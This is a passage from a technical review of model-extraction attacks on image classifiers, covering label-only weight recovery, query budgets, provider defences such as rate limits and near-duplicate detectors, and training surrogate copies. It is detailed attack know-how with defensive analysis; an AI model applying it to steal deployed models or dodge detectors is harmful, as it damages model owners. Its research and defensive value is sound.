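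Carlini and colleagues had remarked that persistent neurons are rare. But a single one that the user fails to recover introduces an error into every neuron of the next layer that depends on it. Consider how the preceding layer's outputs change along the intersection spaces of a target neuron, and let M be the matrix of average products of these changes. The target's weight vector w satisfies Mw = 0. If preceding neuron k is persistent and the user treats it as dead, row and column k disappear from M. The remaining matrix M′ and the remaining weights w′ satisfy

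M′w′ = −w_k·β,

where w_k is the target's weight on the missing neuron, and β is the deleted column without its k-th entry. The right-hand side is zero only if the target ignores the missing neuron or if that neuron's changes are, on average, unrelated to those of the others. Otherwise, w′ no longer solves the user's equations, and the best approximate solution usually points in a slightly different direction.

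More intersection points do not remove this error. When Ito, Miura and Todo left out one persistent neuron in the ninth layer and recovered signatures in the tenth, the error fell at first as they added points, then levelled off. Across widths d from 16 to 256, it was smaller in wider networks, though an attacker can't choose the target's width. The quantity 1 − cos θ, where θ is the angle between the recovered and true signatures, fell roughly in proportion to 1/d for MNIST and 1/d^1.5 for Fashion-MNIST.

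The two sides disagree mainly about depth. For networks with a fixed number of layers, the exponential trend does not rule out an attack that is polynomial in the number of neurons. The trend was also observed in trained networks of one design and has not been proved for all ReLU networks. When the same three authors later extracted networks with four and six hidden layers, they found no persistent neurons.

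### Cross-layer extraction

Ito, Miura and Todo's solution, cross-layer extraction, recovers a persistent neuron from how neurons in the next layer switch on and off. It works because a ReLU that is always active passes on its input unchanged.

Suppose that h₁ and h₂ are the inputs to a layer with two neurons. One is persistent and outputs 2h₁ − h₂ + 10. The other is an ordinary neuron with output q. A neuron in the next layer computes

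3q + 4(2h₁ − h₂ + 10) − 50 = 3q + 8h₁ − 4h₂ − 10

before its ReLU. It switches where this sum is zero, which is a flat surface in the three coordinates q, h₁ and h₂. The user can compute all three, because they depend only on earlier layers and on the ordinary neuron. Solving for the signature in these coordinates gives a multiple of (3, 8, −4), and the ratio 8 : −4 is the ratio of the persistent neuron's weights. The user needs some points at which the ordinary neuron is active and some at which it is inactive. If it were always active, q would itself be a linear function of h₁ and h₂, and the three coefficients would not be unique.

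The constants 10 and −50 merge into −10, so the user cannot recover them separately, but the copy does not need them as long as the persistent neuron stays active. If a layer has several persistent neurons, the user can recover only a weighted sum of their weight vectors from each neuron in the next layer. These sums are also enough for a copy, because a group of neurons that are always active computes a linear function.

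The copy may therefore give a wrong answer when a neuron treated as persistent switches off. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* accepts this error because such inputs are exponentially rare. In that sense, cross-layer extraction gives up exact recovery to keep the number of queries manageable. The guarantee depends on the input distribution, so an attacker who searches for unusual inputs might still find some on which the copy and the original disagree.

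### Weights and signatures that mislead

Even a neuron that switches often may have weights that its intersection points do not reveal. If a preceding neuron is rarely active at the places where the target switches, the user may collect many points without learning the target's weight on it. Ito and colleagues search for a suitable point as follows:

1. Start from a known intersection point of the target neuron.
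2. Move along the intersection of the decision boundary and the target's activation boundary, in the direction that increases the preceding neuron's input. The user can calculate this direction from the recovered layers.
3. Correct the direction whenever the path crosses the activation boundary of an earlier neuron.
4. When the preceding neuron reaches the point where it switches on, move slightly further and look for a new intersection point there.

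A neuron in a later layer may switch on or off during the search and bend the decision boundary. The user has not yet recovered that layer, so they cannot predict the bend, and the search may fail and have to restart from another point. Ito and colleagues try up to 16 starting points.

No search can succeed if the preceding neuron is never active where the target switches. The missing weight may still affect the output at inputs where both neurons are active, and cross-layer extraction can then recover it from a neuron in the next layer. Suppose the target's known weight of 2 appears in the next neuron's signature as 8, and the missing weight appears as −12. The signature scales the target's weights by 8/2 = 4, so the missing weight is −12/4 = −3.

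The grouping step can also produce signatures that belong to no neuron in the current layer. This can happen when two points come from the same neuron in the next layer and the same neurons in the current layer are active at both. Those active neurons act as a single linear function, so the two points look as if they came from one neuron in the current layer. To check a suspicious signature, the user calculates a new input where its activation boundary should meet the decision boundary, and moves to it. If the decision boundary doesn't bend there, the user rejects the signature.

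Another type of false signature occurs only with label-only access. In deep layers, few neurons switch between random inputs, so many intersection points may lie on the same flat piece of the decision boundary. The grouping step can then mistake the normal of this piece for a neuron's weight vector. The user can detect this error without new queries by translating the supposed signature back into the input space. If it is nearly parallel to one of the two measured normals at almost every point in the group, it belongs to the decision boundary.

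With these checks and the cosine method, Ito and colleagues extracted four trained networks from labels alone, two for MNIST and two for Fashion-MNIST. Each had 784 inputs and either four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons. Measurement errors made the signs harder to determine than in the test with 128 neurons per layer, so Ito and colleagues added a final check that every measured normal is a combination of the signatures that the assigned signs make active on its side of the bend. The program counts the violations and repeatedly reverses the sign that removes the most, until no reversal reduces the count.

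The attack recovered every neuron except those active on at most 1% of Gaussian inputs. The MNIST copies agreed with the originals on 98.5% of 100,000 Gaussian inputs for four hidden layers and 99.9% for six. The Fashion-MNIST copies agreed on 100% for four layers and 99.7% for six. Ito and colleagues do not report agreement on images. The networks are also much narrower than the 832-neuron network that Carlini and colleagues analysed with access to its internal states.

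## Query counts on trained networks and on deployed services

Ito and colleagues used about 5.3 billion label queries to extract each network with four hidden layers and about 106 billion for each network with six. At an assumed 1,000 queries a second, these would take two months for the smaller networks and more than three years for the larger ones. The networks have only about 14,000 weights and biases, and training one takes minutes on an ordinary computer.

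### Measured budgets

Chen and colleagues published query counts for single layers in August 2026, a month before these complete extractions. The table lists both sets of runs. In the last row, the program read the network's gradients to find intersection points, so that count is not the number of queries needed with labels alone.

| Source | Network | Access | Recovered | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
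| Chen and colleagues | MNIST, 64 inputs, four hidden layers of 64 | Labels | Layer 1 signatures | 2^24.3 (21 million) |
| Chen and colleagues | Same network | Labels | Layer 2 signatures | 2^30.8 (1.8 billion) |
| Chen and colleagues | Same network | Labels | 26 of 64 signatures in layer 3 | 2^32.2 (4.9 billion) |
| Chen and colleagues | Small convolutional network, 1,024 inputs | Labels | Both convolutional layers | 2^28.4 (342 million) |
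| Chen and colleagues | LeNet-5, 1,024 inputs | Labels | Both convolutional layers | 2^31.0 (2.1 billion) |
| Ito and colleagues | MNIST, 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 16 | Labels | Whole network, 98.5% agreement | 2^32.3 (5.3 billion) |
| Ito and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, same shape | Labels | Whole network, 100% agreement | 2^32.3 (5.3 billion) |
| Ito and colleagues | MNIST, 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 16 | Labels | Whole network, 99.9% agreement | 2^36.6 (106 billion) |
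| Ito and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST, same shape | Labels | Whole network, 99.7% agreement | 2^36.6 (106 billion) |
| Chen and colleagues | 3,072 inputs, three hidden layers of 256 and one of 64 | Labels and gradients | Layer 1 signatures, 238 of 256 in layer 2 | 2^22.8 (7.2 million) |

The agreement rates are for Gaussian inputs. "Whole network" excludes neurons that are active on at most 1% of these inputs. The six-layer MNIST network had three such neurons, and its Fashion-MNIST counterpart had one.

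Chen and colleagues recovered only signatures in the fully connected network, so a working copy would also need the signs. They stopped at 26 neurons in the third layer to keep the comparison with the older method practical, so 26 is not a limit of their attack. The largest error in a recovered parameter grew from about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ in the first layer to 4 × 10⁻¹³ in the second and 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ in the third. Errors in one layer carry over into the next, so a deep network may need more precise measurements than a shallow one.

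Ito and colleagues say that numerical errors and rarely active neurons missed by the attack may explain why their copies sometimes disagree with the originals. Missing neurons cannot explain the lowest agreement rate, 98.5%, because the attack recovered all 64 hidden neurons of that network. The remaining explanation they offer is numerical errors, although the recovered hidden-layer weight vectors were accurate to within 10⁻⁵.

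Recovering the same two convolutional layers of LeNet-5 took about 13 times as many queries with labels as with raw scores. Chen and colleagues cite a raw-score attack that used 2^27.3 queries, or 164 million. They also cite a label-only attack by Sun and colleagues on a version of LeNet-5 that averages neighbouring values instead of taking their maximum. Recovering the second convolutional layer alone took that attack 2^32.3 queries and 191 hours.

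Extracting larger networks has so far required more than labels. Carlini and colleagues used internal states for their trained CIFAR10 network, and labels alone for a network they had constructed themselves. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) combines labels with measurements of the electromagnetic field around a microcontroller. These measurements indicate whether a ReLU is active, so the attacker can treat the network as a series of linear parts.

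Coqueret and colleagues extracted a fully connected network with 1.7 million parameters and a shortened version of the image classifier MobileNetv1. The copies gave the same label as the originals on 93.2% and 88.4% of inputs, respectively. More than 95% of adversarial examples computed on the copies also fooled the originals. The extraction requires physical access to the device, which a customer of a remote service doesn't have.

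### Where the queries go

Since nearly all the queries go into collecting intersection points, dividing the totals by the number of points gives the cost of one point.

| Run | Inputs | Points | Queries per point | Queries per point and input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, layer 2, labels only | 64 | 300,000 | 6,100 | 95 |
| Ito and colleagues, four hidden layers | 784 | 20,000 | 266,000 | 340 |
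| Ito and colleagues, six hidden layers | 784 | 400,000 | 264,000 | 337 |
| Chen and colleagues, gradients read | 3,072 | 100,000 | 72 | 0.02 |

The number of queries per point depends mainly on the number of inputs, because measuring a normal takes one line search per input. It is almost the same for four and six hidden layers. With three normals per point, 784 inputs require 2,352 line searches, which would mean about 113 queries per search. Bisection to double precision takes about 50 steps, so the remaining queries may be spent on finding a starting interval for each search and on failed attempts.

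When the program can read gradients, it needs only 72 queries per point, fewer than the number of inputs. An outsider who can't read them would need 95 to 340 queries per input, or between 290,000 and 1 million queries for each point on this network. The 100,000 points would then take between 29 and 104 billion queries instead of 7.2 million.

The CIFAR10 network of Carlini and colleagues also has 3,072 inputs. They expected a real attack to need about a million points. By a similar estimate, collecting these at 1,000 queries a second would take 9 to 33 years.

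The number of points rises much faster with depth than the number of queries per point. Ito and colleagues collected about 310 points per hidden neuron for the networks with four hidden layers and 4,200 for those with six. They chose round totals that proved sufficient, so smaller ones might also have worked. A separate analysis of the six-hidden-layer networks used only 20,000 points, and some layers yielded fewer than 16 signatures, partly because some neurons were dead and possibly because there were too few points.

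These attacks use far more queries than the theoretical minimum. Fixing 13,546 parameters to an accuracy of about 10⁻⁵ takes roughly 17 bits each, or 230,000 in all, and a label from one of ten classes supplies at most 3.3 bits. Even at one bit per label, 230,000 well-chosen queries could be enough in principle, but the attack used 23,000 times as many.

Computing time is no longer the main obstacle. Ito and colleagues recovered the signatures of the four-layer MNIST network in 25 seconds and those of the six-layer one in 66 minutes. Chen and colleagues recovered the first layer of the network with 3,072 inputs in 6.4 hours, and they estimate that the older grouping method would have needed 94 years.

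Recovering only the span of the first layer takes far fewer queries. The calculation that gives 3.1 million queries for 80 neurons gives about 630,000 for 16 neurons, or ten minutes at 1,000 queries a second. This assumes that the boundary reveals all 16 directions.

### What the extractions assume

Ito and colleagues state four assumptions, which they share with earlier work on label-only extraction:

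- The attacker knows the number of layers and the number of neurons in each.
- The service accepts any real-valued input.
- The network computes with high precision.
- The network is fully connected and uses ReLUs.

Chen and colleagues replace the last assumption when they attack convolutional layers. The second and third assumptions are harder to drop because the attack's accuracy depends on very small differences between inputs.

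An ordinary image service breaks the second assumption in two ways. First, its pixels have a limited range. About half the coordinates of a standard Gaussian input are negative, so the attacker must shift and rescale the input to make it a valid image. Second, each pixel usually has only 256 levels, so bisection along one pixel ends after eight steps.

The error in a normal is easy to estimate if its entries are similar in size. The user changes one pixel by h levels, then searches for the change in a reference pixel that returns the image to the boundary. The search ends with an interval of one level, so its midpoint is typically off by about 0.29 levels, and the ratio of the two weights is off by about 0.29/h. Since the ratios are close to 1 or −1, the error in the direction of the whole normal is also about 0.29/h radians.

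| Sideways distance h in levels | Error in the normal, in radians |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.029 (1.7°) |
| 100 | 0.0029 (0.17°) |
| 255, the full range | 0.0011 (0.07°) |

An error of 10⁻⁵ would require a sideways distance of 29,000 levels, more than 100 times a pixel's range. The table is also optimistic, because it assumes the boundary stays flat over the whole distance and the starting image lies exactly on it.

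The user could average measurements from different starting points on the same flat piece. If the rounding errors were independent, reducing the error from 0.0029 to 10⁻⁵ would take about 84,000 measurements. Each measurement takes 783 searches of eight steps, so a single normal would need more than 500 million queries.

Changing several pixels together can bring an image closer to the boundary, because pixels with small weights shift the score in finer steps. But the attacker does not yet know the weights, and finding a suitable combination resembles the problem Lowd and Meek faced with spam filters whose inputs were words.

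### Limited precision and rounded outputs

A service that accepts real-valued inputs may still compute with fewer digits. Suppose the score is about 1 and changes at a rate of about 1 along the normal. With 784 inputs and a sideways distance of h, a rounding error of p in the score causes an error of about 28p/h in the normal. For h = 0.01, this is 3 × 10⁻¹³ in double precision and 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ in single precision. In half precision, the estimated error is greater than 1, so the measured direction is meaningless. A larger h helps only if the boundary is flat over that distance.

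*Beyond Scalar Probes* (Abad, Carlet and colleagues, 2026) tested signature recovery at all three precisions, but with raw scores. When a single neuron switches, the gradient of every class's score changes by a multiple of the same weight vector. With ten classes, the attacker therefore gets up to ten noisy measurements of that vector's direction and can combine them without further queries. Combining them made the recovered parameters more accurate, especially in single precision.

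Abad and colleagues also tried measuring the gradients with longer steps, which reduces the effect of rounding but could make the results worse at lower precision. The program had to check that both ends of a step lay in the same linear piece of the network, and rounding sometimes made the check pass when they didn't. A label-only attacker faces the same difficulty when choosing h, and has fewer measurements to combine. At an ordinary boundary point, only the two highest scores are equal, so labels reveal the normal only for that pair of classes.

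A provider can also round the scores it returns, which hinders attacks that subtract scores at nearby inputs. For example, an attacker can detect a kink at x by computing f(x + u) + f(x − u) − 2f(x), where f is the score and u is a small step. If the service rounds scores to three decimal places, this expression can be off by 0.002, which may be more than the kink contributes. Label-only attacks don't use the returned scores, so rounding does not affect them if the service chooses the class from the unrounded scores.

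### Unknown architectures

Two groups showed in 2026 that attackers do not always need to know a network's architecture. For convolutional layers, Liu and colleagues used the recovered weight vectors to infer the size and spacing of the patches, along with other details such as whether the network pads the image with zeros or averages neighbouring values before the next layer. Padding cuts off patches at the edge, and averaging produces blocks of equal numbers in the vectors.

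Recovering the architecture adds few queries to the attack. For a small convolutional network with visible scores, recovering all the parameters took 2^20.5 queries, or about 1.5 million. Architecture recovery used 2^17.7 of these, or about 210,000, all of which the attack would have made anyway.

Liu and colleagues used only labels to attack networks with two convolutional layers of the same patch size and spacing. These networks differed only in the number of channels. They also tested a more varied network with three convolutional layers, but used its raw scores instead of labels. Both tests assume 64-bit arithmetic and the ability to query any input, so they remove only one of the obstacles to attacking a real service.

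For fully connected networks, Shen and colleagues guess the width of a hidden layer, starting at 1 and increasing by one. If the guess is too large, the weight vectors recovered for the next layer end in zeros, one for each extra neuron. For example, a guess of 20 for a layer of 16 neurons produces four zeros. They carried out complete extractions this way, but their attack uses raw scores.

Carlini and colleagues argue that labels are enough for the same purpose. An attacker could find the width of each layer by counting the groups of intersection points, and would know that no layers were left once every point belonged to a recovered layer. Shen and colleagues say that no end-to-end experiment had yet tested this idea on deep networks. Liu and colleagues regard the fully connected case as settled. That seems premature for label-only access, particularly because rarely active neurons may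 produce no intersection points, which would make a layer look narrower than it is.

### Prices and rate limits

A provider that charges per prediction can make extraction expensive without detecting it. At $0.0001 per prediction, Amazon's price in 2016, the four-layer extractions would cost about $530,000 each and the six-layer ones $10.6 million. That is more than such small networks are worth, though a valuable model might justify the expense.

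Services commonly limit each account's request rate. At ten queries a second, the smaller extractions would take 17 years and the larger ones 335 years. An attacker with several accounts can split the queries among them to finish sooner, unless the provider recognises that the accounts belong together.

The attack is slow mostly because of the total number of queries, and choosing them adaptively adds little to these times. If the service answered each round within a tenth of a second and set no limit, the 300 or so rounds needed to collect intersection points would take half a minute.

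Rate limits are less effective against attacks that try to extract less. At ten queries a second, the 630,000 queries for a 16-dimensional span would take 17.5 hours. The average of about 2,050 queries that Tramèr and colleagues used to extract a linear model would take less than four minutes.

### Detecting near-identical queries

Bisection is conspicuous because it sends many almost identical inputs. In a 50-step search, the last 40 inputs all fall within about a thousandth of the original segment. An attacker who measures a normal in 784 dimensions repeats the search for every input coordinate, near the same boundary point. If the provider rounds these inputs to 256 levels per pixel, many of them become the same image.

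*PRADA* (Juuti, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector that measures the distance from each of a customer's new queries to the nearest earlier query that received the same label. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve, and the detector raises an alarm when they depart too far from it. In the paper's tests, it detected all the extraction attacks known at the time and raised no false alarms. Those attacks mostly trained copies on artificial inputs, and the tests came years before the label-only weight extractions.

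*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) detects near-duplicate queries directly. It computes a short fingerprint of each image, designed so that very similar images share much of it, and compares it with the fingerprints of earlier queries. This makes it fast even when there are many queries to search. In tests against eight attacks that use queries to construct adversarial examples, Blacklight detected all eight, often after only a handful of queries, and rejecting the flagged queries prevented the attacks from succeeding.

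Neither result measures how well the detectors would work against the extractions in the table. But those attacks send hundreds of thousands of queries around each intersection point, so they should produce many near-duplicates. Some legitimate customers also send similar images, such as successive frames of a video, and a provider has to account for them when setting the alarm threshold.

A fixed batch of independent random inputs does not have this pattern. Two standard Gaussian inputs with 784 coordinates are typically about 40 units apart, and even the closest pair among a million is usually more than 30 apart. A provider may still notice that such inputs look like noise rather than the pictures its customers send.

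Queries fixed in advance can still be near-duplicates. Algorithm 1 of Jayaram and colleagues is non-adaptive, but it sends 785 nearly identical inputs for each gradient. A random batch around a single boundary point is similarly concentrated. Jayaram and colleagues' suggestion that fixed queries may be harder to detect therefore applies only to widely spread inputs, which locate a boundary poorly.

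Researchers have defeated detectors of this kind in later studies, so a provider cannot rely on them alone.

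## Training a copy on returned labels: how much adaptive selection helps

Someone who only needs a model that usually agrees with the original can collect the original's labels for some inputs and train a new network on them, without recovering the weights. Recent studies of this approach use between 1,000 and about 100,000 label queries, while weight recovery takes billions on much smaller networks.

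### The training loop

The adaptive form is the retraining loop that Tramèr and colleagues used on linear models. The user trains a copy on the labels collected so far, uses it to choose or construct the next batch of inputs, and repeats this until the query budget runs out. Randomly chosen inputs require only one round of queries and one training run. The adaptive loop requires more rounds, but not many. An attack that starts with 100 inputs and doubles the total with each new batch reaches 102,400 queries in eleven batches.

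Papernot and colleagues used this doubling in 2017. Moshruba and Parsa (2026), in *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, describe their rule for constructing inputs:

x′ = x + λ·sign(∇L).

L is the copy's loss at x, which measures how badly the copy predicts the label the original returned for x. Each pixel moves by λ in the direction that increases the loss, so the new input lies closer to the copy's decision boundary or past it. The attacker can compute the gradient of L from the copy, without further queries to the original.

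Other attacks choose their queries from a pool of existing images. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025), which surveys 44 attacks on image classifiers, reports that Knockoff Nets (2019) used photographs unrelated to the original classifier's task and trained a reinforcement-learning agent to pick the most useful ones. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) applied active learning to public data and labelled only 10–30% of the pool. *ALDEN* (2026) describes the ActiveThief attack (Pal and colleagues, 2020) in similar terms.

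Active-learning rules often select the inputs about which the copy is least certain. Margin sampling selects the input with the smallest gap between its two highest class probabilities, while entropy sampling uses all the class probabilities and selects the input with the highest entropy. Suppose the copy assigns three classes the probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0 for one image, and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for another. Margin sampling selects the first image, because its gap is 0 instead of 0.1, while entropy sampling selects the second, because its entropy is 1.57 bits instead of 1.

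Diversity rules try to cover the pool evenly, for example by grouping similar inputs and labelling one from each group. If the grouping uses only the inputs, the user can finish it before seeing any labels, so the rule can be non-adaptive.

An attacker without a pool of images can train a second network, called a generator, to produce them. Many of these attacks train the generator to produce images on which the copy does badly, then train the copy on the original's labels for those images.

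According to *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023), Chandrasekaran and colleagues expected in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* that better active-learning methods for synthesising queries would lead directly to better extraction. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* disagrees, arguing that active learning on comparable tasks has produced less impressive results than the extraction literature reports. It attributes much of the reported success to the data that attackers already have.

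### What an agreement rate measures

A copy can perform the task better than the original without reproducing its behaviour. Oliynyk and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 image classifier on CIFAR10 as their original, and it classified 93.61% of test images correctly. They then trained a copy with the same architecture on 45,000 of the original's labels, starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The copy classified 96.67% of test images correctly but agreed with the original on only 93.50%.

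A copy could reach much of this agreement without access to the original. Two classifiers with accuracies of 93.61% and 96.67% must both be right on at least 90.28% of images, so they agree at least that often, even if neither learned from the other. This supports the objection in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, since an attacker with good labelled data could reach a similar agreement rate without querying the original.

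The original's mistakes are more specific to it than its correct labels are. When the original was right, the copy agreed with it 98.44% of the time, but when the original was wrong, the copy gave the same wrong label only 21.13% of the time. Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that the original's accuracy limits the agreement a copy can reach. This is a tendency rather than a strict limit, because one of their copies agreed with its original on 91.95% of images, while the original's accuracy was 91.76%.

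Measured agreement also depends on the choice of test inputs. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that use model explanations, notes that a copy of a decision tree may agree on natural inputs while lacking branches that those inputs never reach. It recommends plotting agreement against the number of queries and comparing how many queries each method needs to reach the same agreement.

If the original answers at random, even a perfect copy cannot always agree with it. Moshruba and Parsa studied spiking networks, whose neurons send brief pulses. Their networks turn each pixel into a random sequence of pulses, so the same image may receive different labels. On uniformly random inputs, their spiking digit classifier returned its most frequent label only 63.6% of the time, so no copy can be expected to agree with it more often than that. A copy trained with Papernot's rule agreed 37.8% of the time,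 or 59.5% of that maximum. The corresponding copy of an ordinary network agreed 60.0% of the time, with a maximum of 100%.

### Random and adaptive selection from the same images

Oliynyk and colleagues compared random selection with three adaptive rules, using only labels. The first, active learning, ranks images by how useful their labels should be to the current copy. The second alters images so that they cross the copy's boundary, and the third combines the two. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 CIFAR10 test images on which the copy agreed with the ResNet-34 original. The copies were smaller, 18-layer networks that started from ImageNet weights.

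| Queries | CIFAR10, random | CIFAR10, best adaptive | CINIC-10, random | CINIC-10, best adaptive | Artificial, random | Artificial, best adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.50 | 84.23 | 71.49 | 71.99 | 66.32 | 68.24 |
| 5,000 | 88.54 | 89.20 | 82.24 | 83.03 | 69.52 | 74.20 |
| 10,000 | 91.01 | 91.93 | 84.69 | 85.95 | 73.40 | 78.55 |
| 20,000 | 92.40 | 92.89 | 87.52 | 88.69 | 76.19 | 78.79 |

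The CIFAR10 queries came from the original classifier's training set. CINIC-10 is another image collection with the same ten classes, and a diffusion model generated the artificial images.

With photographs, adaptive selection added between 0.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Doubling the number of randomly chosen images added more. For example, 10,000 selected CIFAR10 images gave 91.93%, while 20,000 randomly chosen ones gave 92.40%. Selection therefore saved less than half of the labels at these budgets. The comparison also favours selection, because it uses the best of three selection rules at each budget.

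Selection helped more with the artificial images, where active learning with 10,000 queries improved agreement by 3.3 to 5.2 points across three originals. For the original in the table, 10,000 selected images gave better agreement than labelling the whole pool of 45,000, which reached 77.28%. But with 1,000 or 5,000 queries, the effect of active learning ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 3.1. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest that the first batch may have been too small to train the copy to identify valuable images.

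Some of these differences may be chance. When the original network had itself started from ImageNet weights, random selection of artificial images gave 72.14% agreement with 5,000 queries but only 69.16% with 20,000. Extra labels should not normally make a copy worse, so training runs may vary by several points. The largest reported gains from selection are not much bigger than that.

Research on active learning outside extraction gives similar reasons for caution. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026) reports that adaptive rules do not always beat random sampling. It also cites a finding that published results for random sampling differ by up to 13% between studies with the same data and settings, so it recommends repeating the random baseline. In model extraction, *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) found that only a small fraction of earlier attacks could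 be compared with one another.

### The source of the images

The image source made more difference than the selection rule. With 10,000 randomly selected queries, agreement was 91.01% for CIFAR10, 84.69% for CINIC-10 and 73.40% for artificial images. Prior training also mattered. A small network trained from scratch on 1,000 CIFAR10 images agreed with the original on 51.01% of test images, compared with 82.50% for the pretrained 18-layer network.

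The same is true of attacks without photographs. Oliynyk and colleagues list label-only attacks on CIFAR10 classifiers that train a generator during the attack. These attacks used between one million and 20 million queries and produced copies with accuracies of 30% to 88%. A copy trained on 45,000 images from a diffusion model, all fixed in advance, reached an accuracy of 77.10%. The diffusion model had already learned from a vast number of photographs, so the attacker did not really start without data.

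*Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models* (2025) reports an even larger difference at a small budget. With 5,000 label queries, its copy of a CIFAR10 classifier was 81.58% accurate, while DisGuide, an attack that trains its own generator, reached 12.57%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. These figures measure accuracy on the task, and the paper doesn't report how often the copies agreed with the original classifier.

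Another advantage of ordinary photographs for an attacker is that a provider can't flag images resembling its customers' own without also blocking legitimate use, as Oliynyk and colleagues point out. Images altered to cross the copy's boundary may look less ordinary.

### Making new queries from 100 images

Moshruba and Parsa tested attacks in which the attacker has only ten images per class and must construct all other queries from them. Each attack used 102,400 label queries. Three of the four rules for constructing queries follow the copy's gradients. The fourth shifts the brightness or colour of the images at random without using the labels, so the attacker could fix all of its queries in advance.

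The table shows the percent agreement for ordinary networks, averaged over three runs. In each pair, the first figure is for test images and the second is for uniformly random inputs.

| Rule | MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step away from the returned label (Papernot) | 96.1 / 60.0 | 77.5 / 66.3 | 24.4 / 65.4 |
| Five smaller steps away from it | 87.0 / 21.1 | 78.7 / 35.1 | 22.6 / 62.9 |
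| Eleven steps towards a random other class | 98.4 / 62.1 | 80.7 / 66.6 | 24.9 / 60.3 |
| Random brightness or colour shift | 83.4 / 30.9 | 72.8 / 63.2 | 30.7 / 14.6 |

On the two grey-scale data sets, every adaptive rule did better on test images than the random shifts, by up to 15 points. But the random rule is a weak baseline there. It makes four variants of each image, and a grey image can only become lighter or darker by a fixed amount, so at least two of the four are duplicates. The experiment therefore does not measure how well the adaptive rules would do against 102,400 different digits.

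On CIFAR10, the random colour shifts gave the best agreement on photographs and by far the worst on random inputs, so the better strategy depends on which inputs the attacker cares about. Every copy agreed with the original on less than a third of the photographs. The small network that Oliynyk and colleagues trained from scratch reached 51% with only 1,000 different photographs. The two studies used different networks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that altering the same 100 photographs cannot make up for a lack of variety.

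### Does a coarse boundary explain the small gain?

Adaptive selection may help only modestly because a copy that agrees with a deep network on 90% of images needs only a rough version of the network's boundary. The same is true of a copy that agrees with a linear classifier on 97% of inputs, and at that level the lower bounds for fixed and adaptive queries are almost equal. If this is the whole explanation, adaptive selection should help little at moderate agreement and more as the required agreement rises.

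An engineering study, *Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026), fits this prediction. It trained networks to predict numbers, using a rubber car-window seal as its example, and measured success by R², the share of the variation in the data that the predictions explain. Random and active selection needed similar numbers of labels to reach 0.90. To reach 0.96, random selection needed 30,000 labels and active selection 15,000. Random selection did not reach 0.98 within 100,000 labels. The result depends on the measure, though, because the best model trained with active selection had a lower mean squared error than the best trained with random selection but a higher mean absolute error.

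Targeted adversarial examples also test the prediction, because their success depends on whether the copy has the right class beyond each part of the boundary. Moshruba and Parsa built such examples on their copies and counted how often the original returned the intended class. On Fashion-MNIST, the examples succeeded in 53.7% of cases for the copy trained using the rule that moves towards random classes and in 12.1% for the copy trained using random shifts, although the two copies differed by only eight points in test agreement.

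Other results contradict the explanation:

- With artificial images, the largest gain in the table, 5.2 points, came when random selection gave 73% agreement. Selection from photographs gained far less at about 90%.
- With CIFAR10 images, adaptive selection removed about 10%, 6%, 10% and 6% of the remaining disagreement at the four budgets, with no upward trend. With CINIC-10 the share did rise, from 2% to 9%.
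- *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) found that its attack, which selects queries by clustering, had a greater advantage when fewer queries were available. Small selected batches covered more classes than random ones, and the difference disappeared as the budget grew.

In the artificial-image and graph experiments, selection seems to compensate for a poor or uneven set of inputs. The artificial images were easy to classify. A copy trained on 10,000 randomly chosen ones agreed with the original on 92.38% of other artificial images but on only 73.40% of CIFAR10 photographs. Many of the labels probably added little information, so a rule that avoided the easiest images could help even while the boundary was still coarse.

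In Moshruba and Parsa's digit experiment, raising the number of queries under Papernot's rule from 800 to 102,400 reduced the copy's disagreement with the original only from 10.2% to 3.7%. This counts against another of the explanation's assumptions, that adaptive training becomes efficient when an attacker demands high precision. Unlike bisection, the training loop does not guarantee steady progress. It places new inputs near the copy's boundary, which may be far from the original's, and the trained copy may not fit every label.

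Selecting from a pool further limits how much adaptive queries help, as it does for linear classifiers, because the pool may contain few images near the original classifier's boundary. Once the attacker has labelled the entire pool, adaptive selection makes no difference.

The gain is small partly because a copy can reach moderate agreement with the original classifier without a precise boundary, and partly because current training methods make poor use of the precision that adaptive queries could provide.

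### Combining training with recovered weights

*Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, working draft, October 2026) tries to add that precision by starting from partly recovered weights. Its method first recovers signatures from intersection points. It then estimates the biases, fits an output layer to returned labels and searches for signs that make the copy agree with those labels. Finally, it trains the remaining parameters while preserving the recovered directions. The draft compares the result with distillation, which here means training a copy on the original's labels without recovering directions first.

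The intended attacker sees only labels, but the experiments did not carry out a label-only attack. Although later stages were fitted to labels, the extraction program also read score differences, gradients, hidden activations and true weights. For Leaky ReLU networks, whose neurons have a small slope instead of zero on the inactive side, it even compared candidate directions with the true ones before accepting them. On one ReLU network, withholding only the score differences reduced the number of accepted directions from 142 of 256 to 24.

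The results do show how far accuracy, agreement and recovered structure can diverge.

| Original network | Directions accepted | Accuracy of original | Accuracy of combined copy | Agreement, combined copy | Agreement, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data, ReLU | 139 of 256 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR10, ReLU | 499 of 832 | 51.79% | 46.60% | 56.40% | 50.33% |
| CIFAR10, Leaky ReLU | 807 of 832 | 51.18% | 46.60% | 58.29% | 52.86% |

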